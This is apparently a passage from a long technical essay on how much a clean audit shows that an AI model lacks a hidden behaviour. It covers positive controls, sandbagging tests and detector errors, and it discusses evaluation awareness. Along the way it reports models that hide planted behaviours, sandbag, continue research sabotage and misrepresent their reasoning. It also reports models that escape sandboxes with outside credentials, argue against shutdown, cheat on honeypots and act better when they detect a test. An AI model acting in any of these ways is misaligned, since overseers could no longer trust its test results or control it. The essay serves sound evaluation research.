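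These success rates can't be used directly as q1 and q0 in Kaur's formula, because every audit ends with ten guesses, even if the model is clean, and an agent that tends to guess "sycophancy" about any model will sometimes be right. For a claim about one behaviour, q0 is the share of audits of clean models in which that behaviour is among the ten guesses. The number of models also limits the Bayes factor. Even a procedure that caught all 56 would have a lower bound of 95% on its detection rate and a Bayes factor of 19. If the four versions of each behaviour always gave the same result, there would effectively be only 14 controls, and the factor would be 5.

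### Checking the controls themselves

A missed positive control is informative only if the model really shows the behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. These were smaller versions built on Qwen3-14B and trained on conversations with the stricter concealment. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts written to trigger it, and the 95% interval for its lead over the original Qwen3-14B had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points.

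Only seven of the 13 models passed. The six that failed included those meant to flatter users, promote themselves, defer to mistaken users and favour Russia. Training may still have affected the models that failed, since a subtle bias may not dominate an answer and the original model may already flatter people. Sheshadri and colleagues had used a weaker standard for the larger models, requiring each to show its behaviour more strongly than the untrained Llama did.

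The choice of standard changes what a detection rate means. If a test catches the seven clear cases and misses the other six, its detection rate is 54% on all 13 models and 100% on those that passed the screen. The higher figure describes only blatant behaviours, so it does not apply to an assistant that plants flaws rarely or ambiguously. Publishing both figures, with the screening rule, avoids this problem.

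An accidental flaw can also make controls too easy to spot. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models continued past the end of an answer and invented the user's reply. This happened because an average of 11.2% of the examples in the stricter concealment training had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The worst model did this in 66.3% of its responses to a set of test prompts. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Otherwise, a test could have separated these models from clean ones by the invented replies alone, without detecting any planted behaviour.

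### Testing how easily a model learns the behaviour

An audit that relies on prompts can succeed only if some prompt comes close enough to the trigger. The method that Kane and colleagues propose, limited-parameter fine-tuning, instead measures how readily a model learns the suspected behaviour. It has four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour, without the context that might trigger it.
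2. Train the model on them, usually for 100 steps, while updating only a random fraction of the trainable parameters.
3. Score how strongly the model now shows the behaviour on new prompts, and divide by its score after the same training with all the trainable parameters.
4. Repeat the measurement on a model believed not to have the behaviour, or on the same model with examples of a behaviour it is believed not to have.

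A model that already misbehaves in some narrow context should need less training to misbehave everywhere. This difference shows only when training updates an intermediate fraction of the parameters. If it updates too few, no model learns anything, and if it updates too many, they all learn the behaviour.

Kane and colleagues first tried the method on five small models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. For example, one ignored obvious dangers and another argued against its own shutdown. Each model had a twin trained on the same prompts with good answers. Ten attacks designed to expose the behaviour, with 100 outputs per model per attack, did not distinguish the models from their twins. After training with 5% of the parameters, each model showed its bad behaviour more strongly than its twin did.

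The method also separated all seven screened AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly with 10–20% of the trainable parameters. Here the training examples were related to the planted behaviour but did not demonstrate it. For the model sceptical of AI laws, for instance, the examples dismissed companies' internal safety checks and urged rapid release.

The developer of the coding assistant could train it on examples of planted flaws. If it learned no faster than a trusted earlier version, that null result would not depend on guessing the trigger. The strength of this evidence is not yet known, because Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. Even if the AuditBench result counts as seven detections in seven attempts, the lower bound on the detection rate is 65%. At that rate, and with no false alarms, a null result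 would reduce the odds that the behaviour is present by a factor of 2.9. The developer would also have to already suspect planted flaws, and a positive result would not reveal what triggers them.

In one case from Kane and colleagues, a larger search contradicts a null result. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so. Kane and colleagues' test prompts did not elicit this behaviour, but a much larger automated search by Neil Chowdhury and colleagues, published in July 2026, had already found prompts that did. Someone who had seen only the weaker test would have had a null result for a behaviour that the model does have.

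The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. Limited-parameter fine-tuning gave the same result as the search for all three behaviours. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters brought the model to 64% of its fully trained score for the false claims about code and 0% for the other two. Getting the same results from two such different methods is some evidence that the two null results are right, though neither method has a known miss rate.

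### Do planted behaviours resemble ones that arise in ordinary training?

A detection rate measured on planted behaviours applies to the real assistant only if its flaws are about as hard to find as the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of its internal representations, whereas a behaviour that emerges over the whole of training may be more diffuse. Kaur also points out that if the real model acts differently when it infers that it is being evaluated, a rate measured on a reference model will overstate how well the test detects the behaviour.

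There are also reasons to expect the opposite. AuditBench deliberately trained its models not to confess, while a bad habit that a model picked up by accident may be obvious once someone asks about the right subject. Experiments by Kane and colleagues give limited evidence that at least one method transfers. Besides the Qwen case, they tested a tendency of Google's Gemma3-27b-it to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation, which nobody had planted for the experiment. Gemma needed fewer parameters than two other models to learn to do this everywhere. However, the fraction it needed was 15–25% in one comparison and 5% in another, so an auditor would struggle to choose it in advance.

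Experience with deployed models is less reassuring. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its auditing before release had not warned it of misalignment of that severity. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted scope. The case gives no detection rate, because incidents rather than a stronger test exposed the failure, but it does show that extensive auditing can miss a serious problem.

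A developer can include uncertainty about transfer in the calculation. Suppose the test catches 90% of planted flaws. The developer thinks there is a 70% chance that flaws from ordinary training would be equally easy to catch, and that otherwise the test would catch only 30%. The overall detection rate is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 72%, and the Bayes factor falls from 10 to 3.6. The 70% is a guess, but the developer can inform it by testing controls made in several ways. A test that does equally well on all of them is more likely to do well on a behaviour that nobody planted. Such consistency may be rare, since AuditBench's results for text continuation ranged from about 31% to over 80% depending on the training.

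### Checking the scorer

When a test misses a positive control, either the model did not misbehave or the scorer failed to detect it. In the 520-task evaluation, a person checks only the programs that the scoring model flags, so they can remove false alarms but cannot find the flaws it missed. Reading a sample of the unflagged programs helps little if flaws are rare, because the sample will probably contain none.

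Inserting known flaws is more efficient. The developer could put flaws into 50 sound programs, mix them with the others and see how many the scorer catches. If it catches 45, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is 80%, and the upper bound on the assistant's flaw rate rises from 0.57% to 0.72%. Some of the inserted flaws should be subtle, since an assistant that hides flaws in its programs would not choose obvious ones.

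A 2026 study of covert scheming had two misleading detectors. In one scenario, an AI agent learned that a harmful successor was about to be deployed alongside it. A detector that counted only secret actions gave a rate of 12% for Claude Opus 4.6, which made the model look nearly indifferent. But the model had responded in all 60 runs. In 88% of them it objected openly, for example by flagging the plan in its report, and the detector had no category for open objections.

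The detector measured covert action correctly, so a claim that the model seldom sabotaged its successor would have been correct. The mistake was to treat the rate of covert action as a measure of whether the model reacted at all. The researchers had nearly dropped another model from the study because its rates of covert action were between 0% and 8%. They later found that it responded in about 80% to 90% of runs, almost always openly. A scorer with separate categories for doing nothing, objecting openly and acting covertly would have prevented both misreadings.

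The other detector reported violations that had not happened. Its results suggested that OpenAI's o1 misbehaved 40 percentage points more often when it believed it was in deployment than when it believed it was under evaluation. Some tasks began with an output file that contained an empty list. The detector checked this file before the model had written anything, found the required items missing and recorded a covert violation for the whole run. Of 712 affected runs, 676 (95%) were false positives, and o1's gap fell to zero after the correction. More runs would not have helped, since the same error would have recurred in each.

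The researchers found both problems by reading transcripts. They then wrote a new classifier and compared its labels with one person's on 35 transcripts that they had not used to develop it. The classifier and the person agreed on all 35 about whether the response was covert, open or absent. But only nine of the responses were open objections, so at 95% confidence the classifier could still miss up to 28% of those. A tighter limit for one kind of response requires labelling more examples of that kind.

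### When the tester adapts to the model

When an attacker chooses each message based on the last answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial. The detection rate is then the share of complete campaigns against positive controls that succeed, and it applies only to campaigns with the same budget and rules. For example, a rate measured by spending a week on each control does not apply to an afternoon spent attacking the real assistant.

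Human campaigns are difficult to repeat often enough to estimate a detection rate precisely. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective in a model. A detection rate of 75% would give a null result a Bayes factor of 4 in favour of absence. With only four teams, however, the 95% lower bound on that rate is 25%, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.3. The same people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so the AuditBench team used automated agents, which start afresh each time.

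Even fresh campaigns may all miss the same behaviour. Across the four versions of each behaviour, the AuditBench agent with ordinary chat identified excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 audits, but deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Suppose a model may have one of these two behaviours, each equally likely, and three audits in a row find neither. Cubing the average miss rate of 40% gives a 6% chance of three misses, or a Bayes factor of about 16 against the model having either behaviour. But three misses are very unlikely for the first behaviour and happen about 40% of the time for the second, so the average chance is about 20% and the correct factor is about 5. More audits of the same kind would mainly rule out the behaviour that the agent was already good at finding.

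This is another way that coverage limits what a battery of tests can find. Changing the operator's random seed does not remove the limit, but giving the next campaign to a team with different methods might. The AuditBench agent that read Petri's summaries did worse overall than the agent with chat alone, but it identified deference to users in 41 of 64 audits. An auditor who had already run the chat-only agent several times would therefore learn more about that behaviour by switching to the agent that reads Petri's summaries.

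### Claims that a model cannot do something

Developers sometimes want to claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which is stronger than claiming that it does not use one. A low score on prompted tasks only weakly supports the stronger claim, because the prompts may be poor or the model may be sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it can). Sheshadri and colleagues report that in an earlier auditing exercise, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

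In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built positive controls for this problem called password-locked models, which answer correctly when the prompt contains a certain password and do badly otherwise. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes such locks in eleven models that answer multiple-choice questions and in one that writes code. The tester can use the password to confirm that the model has the ability, then measure how much of it an auditor recovers without the password.

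According to Kane and colleagues, a small amount of fine-tuning revealed the locked abilities in the 2024 work. They also cite experiments on unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove an ability, in which a few steps of further training brought the unwanted behaviour back. If a model already has a skill, fine-tuning only has to get the model to use it. Failure after fine-tuning is therefore usually better evidence of inability than failure after prompting.

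Later results show that it is not always better. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on four Mistral-based models. Two had password locks, and two had undergone circuit breaking, which *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes as retraining that pushes a model's internal representations away from their original values. The table gives each method's accuracy.

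| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

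On the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt recovered far more than either kind of fine-tuning. A tester who had used only fine-tuning on the second model would have put its accuracy at about 20%, when it could reach at least 51%. On the circuit-broken models, the five examples did much worse than fine-tuning in one case and slightly worse in the other. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between repetitions. A developer who wants to claim that a model can't do something should try several methods and use the highest score, since each score is a lower limit on what the model can do.

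Fine-tuning can cause a false alarm by teaching the model a skill it did not have. To check for this, evaluators can give the same examples and number of training steps to a negative control, a model known to lack the skill. If the control improves as much as the model under test, the improvement is not evidence of a hidden ability. The developer may still need to worry about the improvement if users or people who steal the model could do the same training.

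Password locks are also imperfect positive controls. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that they may be easier to undo than sandbagging that comes from a model's own goals or its reasoning about the situation. The paper's exercise had ten models and one team of auditors, which it says was too few to estimate a detection rate. The exercise also used ability tests with clear correct answers. Sandbagging may be harder to detect on open-ended work, such as finding a weakness in a large codebase, where a poor result can look like an honest failure.

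## Allowing for a model that behaves differently under test

If the coding assistant plants flaws only in tasks it thinks are real, 520 clean outputs may show only that the tasks looked like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. It undermines a null result only if it also changes the model's behaviour, so testers need to know how often the model recognises the test and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

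A model can behave differently under test without intending to. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes incidental awareness, in which a model has overfitted to regularities in test inputs, from strategic dependence, in which it uses those regularities to pursue different aims in different contexts. For example, an assistant might write careful code for textbook exercises because it was trained on many of them, and write worse code for users without planning to. The paper argues that evaluators cannot tell the two apart from test outputs. A model also doesn't have to identify tests with certainty, since any consistent difference between test inputs and real ones can be enough to change its behavior.

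### One recognition behind many clean outputs

More trials reduce ordinary sampling error but may do nothing about evaluation awareness. They do help if the assistant recognises each test independently of the others. Suppose it plants a flaw in 1% of the tasks it classifies as real and in none that it classifies as tests. If it has a 50% chance of recognising each test, it has a 7.4% chance of planting no flaws in 520 tests and almost no chance of planting none in 5,200.

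The tasks probably share whatever reveals that they are tests, though, such as an unusually tidy set of files, and the same model reads all of them. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the assistant recognises every task in the battery as a test and a 50% chance that it recognises none. It then has a 50.3% chance of passing all 520 tasks and a 50.0% chance of passing all 5,200, so the extra tasks cost the developer a good deal of money and barely change the chance of a pass.

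Let w be the probability that a model with the behaviour recognises the battery and behaves well throughout. The Bayes factor for absence cannot exceed 1/w, just as untested triggers limit it to 1/(1 − g), where g is the probability that the battery contains the trigger. If both problems are present and w is the same whether or not the trigger is in the battery, the limit is

1/(1 − g(1 − w))

With g = 0.9 and w = 0.2, the separate limits are 10 and 5, but the joint limit is 3.6.

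Tests of ability have the same weakness. A model that recognises an ability test and deliberately underperforms will score low each time, so adding questions only narrows the error bar around the wrong score. Fine-tuning the model on the skill, as in the previous section, is a better response.

### Why a clean test is weak evidence against scheming

Redwood Research doubts behavioural testing largely because many trials would share the same failures. It asks for a Bayes factor of about 20 against scheming, which is a model's deliberate subversion of the safety measures around it. That figure comes from two error rates a developer might accept, blocking 10% of harmless models and deploying 5% of schemers. A pass must then be 0.90/0.05, or 18, times as likely for a harmless model as for a schemer. If the prior probability of scheming is 20%, the chance that the developer tests a schemer and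 deploys it is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. Schemers make up slightly more of the models that pass, 1.4%, because the test also blocks some harmless models.

If a developer trusts a method at 90%, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is harmless by only 9, because a harmless model passes with probability 0.9 and a schemer with probability 0.1. The remaining 10% is doubt about the method itself, including the possibility that a capable schemer would behave well whenever it might be under test. Running the method a hundred times would not reduce that doubt. Redwood concludes that a developer can rely on a method only if it has no plausible way to fail.

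Automated methods can search harder for bad behaviour by looking for whatever input makes a model behave worst, but a hard enough search also makes harmless models misbehave. Suppose such a search finds bad behaviour in 99% of schemers and 95% of harmless models. Finding bad behaviour would then raise the odds that a model is a schemer by a factor of only 1.04. Finding none would raise the odds that it is harmless by a factor of 5, but only one harmless model in 20 would produce that result.

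Redwood considers two ways to make a harder search more informative. Testers could look at how easily they found the failures, on the theory that a schemer has more of them, but nobody knows how many the same model would have if it were not scheming. They could also look for coherent, goal-directed failures, but a search that selects for coherent bad behaviour may find it in a harmless model too. Developers have good reason to train a model on inputs like those in the test, because this makes it more resistant to misuse. But the training can make a clean result even less informative, because it also makes a schemer more likely to pass.

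Redwood assumes only that testing methods will keep improving at their recent pace, so a large advance in reading a model's internal state could weaken the argument. For now, I think anyone who claims a factor of 20 should explain why the chance of a shared failure is below 5%.

### What weaker evidence can still do

A factor of 20 is a suitable standard for a safety case, an argument meant to justify deployment, when the developer plans few other protections against scheming. A smaller factor can still be useful to a developer with other protections. Suppose a test blocks half of all schemers and no harmless models. A pass gives a factor of only 2, but using the test halves the developer's chance of deploying a schemer, say from 20% to 10%.

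Redwood Research accepts this point. It thinks the weakest schemers might be careless enough for simple tests to catch, and recommends behavioural testing as one part of a larger plan. For a developer that is reasonable but in a hurry, it would put three times as much effort into other AI control techniques as into behavioural testing. These techniques are meant to keep a deployment safe even if the model is scheming.

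Several weak pieces of evidence can also combine into strong evidence. Three sources with factors of 2, 3 and 4 give a combined factor of 24 if each would fail for its own reasons. Two batteries that a model could recognise by the same signs do not meet that condition. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 combines evidence in this way, using prior expectations (from earlier models and from what training rewards), the results of an alignment assessment, and the claim that the model could not have undermined that assessment. That claim covers evaluation awareness and the realism of the tests, and without it the assessment would be much weaker evidence.

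### UK AISI's research-sabotage evaluations

UK AISI has published two rounds of the research-sabotage tests described in the first section. It shared early results from the first round in November 2025 and expanded the tests in 2026. Tests of the later models also gave a null result.

| | 2025 round | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, pre-release versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview |
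| Scenarios | Five sets, built from four factors | 297 |
| Confirmed unprompted sabotage | None | None |
| Refusals | Frequent for Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview | Near zero for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
| Models could tell the sabotage scenarios from real use when asked | Yes, for the three Claude models; GPT-5 not tested | Yes |

In the 2025 round, Souly and colleagues varied the purpose and method of the research, the threat to the model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. The purposes included routine ones, such as improving performance in mathematics, and ones that seemed likely to provoke resistance, such as reducing models' tendency to preserve themselves. Another model, Sonnet 4.5, played the user and produced the tool outputs.

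The published counts make it hard to calculate a bound from these results. Souly and colleagues do not state how many runs they made. For the 2026 round, if each model attempted each of the 297 scenarios once and the outcomes were independent, the 95% upper bound on each model's sabotage rate would be 1.0%. But the scenarios combine the same few motivations and methods, so the outcomes are probably correlated, which would make the real bound higher.

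Refusals also reduce the evidence, because a model that declines a task has no chance to sabotage it covertly. The 2025 zero result for Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview therefore covers fewer completed tasks than runs. When working alone, these models often submitted tasks as finished without attempting them. The 2026 zero results for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview are more informative in this respect.

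The grading model's detection rate was also not measured. In 2025 it flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. People reviewed a subset of these and judged them all false alarms, mostly because the model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. Souly and colleagues note that a grader is difficult to tune without any confirmed sabotage. Positive controls like those in the previous section would have helped.

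#### How the institute measured realism

A model might recognise a test from the environment, such as an implausible tool output, or from the task. To separate these two sources, Souly and colleagues collected records of their own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They summarised the recorded tasks and ran them through the simulated environment they had built for the tests. This gave them real tasks in a real setting, real tasks in a simulated setting, and sabotage scenarios in a simulated setting.

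They then asked each Claude model to compare pairs of transcripts and say which was more likely to come from an evaluation. They also showed each model single transcripts, presented as its own past work, and asked whether it had been under evaluation. When both transcripts in a pair involved ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance, and the best, the Opus 4.5 preview, was right 62% of the time. They had built the environment on Petri, and Sonnet 4.5 judged it less like an evaluation than the standard version of Petri 74% of the time.

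The models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary use, often because the stakes were higher than in the staff's everyday work. Souly and colleagues point out that awareness caused by the task is less of a problem if the same tasks arise in deployment, since a model would be equally suspicious there. This argument is good when applied to routine tasks but weaker for rare, high-stakes opportunities, because nobody has deployment records showing how often they arise or how models react to them.

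The models mentioned testing unprompted less often than these prompted results might suggest. The Opus 4.5 preview raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Mentioning a test doesn't mean a model believed it was in one, and the models often went on to treat the scenario as real. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but UK AISI could not read its reasoning, so this null result is weak evidence that GPT-5 did not suspect a test.

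The test procedure could also hide some awareness of being tested. The model playing the user could roll a conversation back and try again if the tested model became suspicious, so measured awareness is lower in the final versions of conversations than across all versions. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure may find a version in which the awareness is hidden rather than absent, though they expect the effect to be small with current models.

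#### Continuing someone else's sabotage

The 2026 round added a test that produced positive results. In UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, a separate model wrote the beginning of a sabotage attempt, including its reasoning, and the testers presented this to the tested model as its own past work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. When Mythos Preview continued an attempt whose history contained reasoning about sabotage, its outputs misrepresented that reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

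These rates are consistent with the null result, which concerned sabotage that a model starts without prompting, but they rule out the broader claim that Mythos Preview will never sabotage research. UK AISI considers this evidence less direct because a model may seldom inherit such a history in practice. The institute also does not know whether a model that continues sabotage is more likely to start it.

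In *Investigating models for misalignment*, UK AISI called the 2025 null result encouraging initial evidence but warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success. After the 2026 round also produced a null result, the institute said it could not rule out that awareness of being tested had changed the models' behaviour.

### How developers qualify low rates of misbehaviour

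More than one company's models show evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites documents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that report it. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model talked about being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, show how a developer can qualify a low rate of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as well aligned, with an overall rate about as low as its predecessor's. But during its automated audits, it also altered the model's activations to suppress the internal representation of being tested. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially misuse and cooperation with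 harmful instructions from whoever set the model up. Results on other evaluations changed little.

Anthropic offered two explanations. The first is that Opus 4.6 may be more willing to assist misuse in realistic conditions than it appeared in the audits. The second is that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. It would then also be suspicious of a real misuse request, and suppressing that suspicion would make it look more willing to help than it is. A developer could try to distinguish between these explanations by replaying real misuse attempts without suppression. If the model complied more often than in the audits, that would favour the first explanation, provided the requests were otherwise alike.

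Later cards contain similar qualifications. Anthropic reported that stated awareness was significantly higher in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. For Opus 4.8, it described "concerning hints" of awareness and of reasoning about how graders would score outputs, but said the effects on behaviour appeared modest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents of misbehaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, not because of a measurement of awareness.

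An evaluator who checks only what a model writes can miss most signs that it is aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, says that the model privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts. Of individual turns, 6.5% showed awareness only in the model's activations and 0.8% only in its text.

#### Claude Mythos 5.2

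The question became more pressing in November 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to confine the model) and tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Both new models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

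The fall from 21% to 3.1% could therefore reflect better conduct, better recognition of the test, or both. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) provides limited evidence on this question. In automated audits, a judge used readings of the model's internals to score each transcript on whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. Scores reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

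Opus 5.5 escaped the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, about a sixth of Mythos 5.1's rate, even though the two models had nearly the same awareness score. The amount of awareness alone can't explain that difference. The comparison is loose because the scores come from the audits, not the sandbox scenarios, but it suggests that a low escape rate does not require unusually high awareness.

cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic reported how common awareness was without estimating how much it changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. One partial remedy is to report misbehaviour separately for transcripts with and without signs of awareness. If 43% of the 520 coding tasks showed such signs, 296 would remain, and zero hits in those would give an upper bound of 1.0% instead of 0.57%. That bound would still be too optimistic if the internal readings missed some awareness, or if the remaining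 tasks were the ones that offered the least temptation.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

For some models, recognising a test seems to make little difference. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.1 on a honeypot, a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat, with and without an added line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. In the study of covert scheming described earlier, the apparent effect of awareness on OpenAI's o1 disappeared when the researchers corrected a faulty detector.

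The same line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. According to peralice, this seems to be the first model whose cheating depends on whether it is told it is under test. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment for this comparison, and peralice calls the findings tentative. On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it still exploited the scoring of a programming task that was not designed as a trap. An evaluator who used only honeypots would have overestimated how much the model's honesty had improved.

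A result for one generation of models is therefore poor evidence about the next. Measuring the effect on a behaviour that never appears doesn't help either. If the coding assistant planted no flaws with or without a line about testing, the developer would be comparing zero with zero, and would need a positive control or a different misbehaviour that the assistant shows at a measurable rate.

The bound depends heavily on the size of the effect. Suppose the assistant recognises every test task and no real one. If recognition cut its flaw rate by the same proportion as it cut Fable 5.2's cheating, an upper bound of 0.57% under test would correspond to 2.8% in use. With Fable 5.1's figures, it would be 0.62%. These figures are illustrations, since recognition may affect planted flaws differently from cheating. If recognition suppresses flaws completely, no multiplier can correct the bound.

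More realistic tests provide a different kind of evidence. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compared ordinary automated audits with more realistic ones that started from the same scenario descriptions. The table shows how many transcripts received a concerning score.

| Behaviour | Model | Ordinary audits | More realistic audits |
|---|---|---|---|
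| Going along with a harmful request that looks legitimate | Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 19 |
| Going along with a harmful request that looks legitimate | Opus 4.8 | 3 | 6 |
| Misreporting during long tasks | Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 17 |
| Misreporting during long tasks | Opus 4.8 | 5 | 14 |

The realistic audits also covered different trigger conditions. Either the realism or the new conditions could have produced the extra hits, so reduced awareness may not explain the whole increase. In the ordinary audits, the models refused blunt requests at once and kept refusing. The realistic audits hid the harmful part inside routine work, built up to it gradually, or had someone with apparent authority overrule the model's objection. Sonnet 4.6 often continued after its own reasoning had identified the problem.

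### Which remedy addresses which doubt

| Remedy | Doubt it addresses | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| More realistic users, files and tool outputs | The environment gives the test away | The task itself may give it away |
| Tasks taken from deployment records | Test tasks differ from what users send | The records may lack rare or future situations |
| Telling the model that it is or is not under test | A stated cue changes its behaviour | It may react differently when it works this out unaided |
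| Suppressing the internal representation of being tested | Recognition changes its behaviour, even if unstated | Suppression may be incomplete or have side effects |
| Checking outputs during deployment | Behaviour in use differs from behaviour under test | Harm may come first, and the scorer may miss it |

The wording of a cue can matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a particular marker more often when its situation is presented as an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency almost to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated. A developer who tells the coding assistant only that it is "deployed" may therefore leave much of its evaluation awareness in place.

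In the same experiments, altering the activations worked less well than changing the prompt. thezvi also notes Anthropic's finding that such interventions on Opus 4.6 reduced stated awareness but had little effect on unstated awareness. If suppression leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, the developer therefore has to show that it removed the awareness, which depends on how reliable internal readings are. If behaviour gets worse, the developer has to check that the intervention didn't just damage the model, for example by testing whether an equally large but unrelated change to its activations has the same effect.

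For the coding assistant, deployment records are probably the best place to start, because users already send it the kind of task the claim is about. With users' permission, the developer could run the assistant on past requests with their original files and have the scorer look for flaws. This would reduce w for ordinary requests. It would help less with behaviour that appears only when the stakes are unusually high. For that, the developer would still need constructed scenarios and protections that do not depend on the test having worked.

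## Why finding no internal feature is ambiguous

A developer who worries that the coding assistant recognised its 520 tasks as a test can examine the model's activations, the values each layer computes for every token, as well as the code it wrote. If the assistant knowingly hid a flaw, some pattern in the activations, called an internal feature, might represent the fact that the code is insecure or the aim of misleading the user. If the developer searches the activations from all 520 tasks and finds no such feature, either the assistant has none or the search missed it.

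Researchers look for internal features in three main ways:

- An activation probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one. Researchers record the activations h on examples with and without some property, then fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is higher when the property is present.
- A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It approximates h as b + Dz, where D is a learned dictionary of directions and z lists how active each entry is. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and heavy use of the dictionary, so each input activates only a few entries. Researchers name an entry after reading the texts that activate it.
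- An intervention changes the activations while the model is running. Ablation removes a direction and steering adds one, and researchers then check whether the output changes.

Each method can give a null result for several reasons besides true absence.

| Method | What a null result looks like | Explanations other than absence |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | The scores do not separate examples with the property from examples without it, or the probe never fires on new inputs | Wrong layer or token; non-linear encoding; labels that fit a different property equally well |
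| Sparse autoencoder | No entry matches the concept, or the matching entry stays inactive | The dictionary lacks the concept; several entries share it; a more specific entry takes over; the entry misses some relevant inputs |
| Intervention | The output does not change | Wrong direction; incomplete removal; too small an addition; a backup pathway |

### Probes that read the wrong place or the wrong form

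Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as its AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

Whether a probe finds a feature can depend on which layer is tested. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, fitted probes to read a fact with two possible values from Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. When the prompt stated the fact, probes could read it perfectly by layer 4. When the model had to work the fact out from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them, probes did no better than chance through layer 16 but reached an AUROC of 1.000 in later layers. Someone who tested only layer 16 would have concluded that the model had not worked out the answer.

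The token position is also hard to choose because different model families put different numbers of formatting tokens before the answer. A probe placed three tokens back therefore reads a different kind of token in Llama than in Gemma. A null result in one family and a positive result in the other might reflect only that difference.

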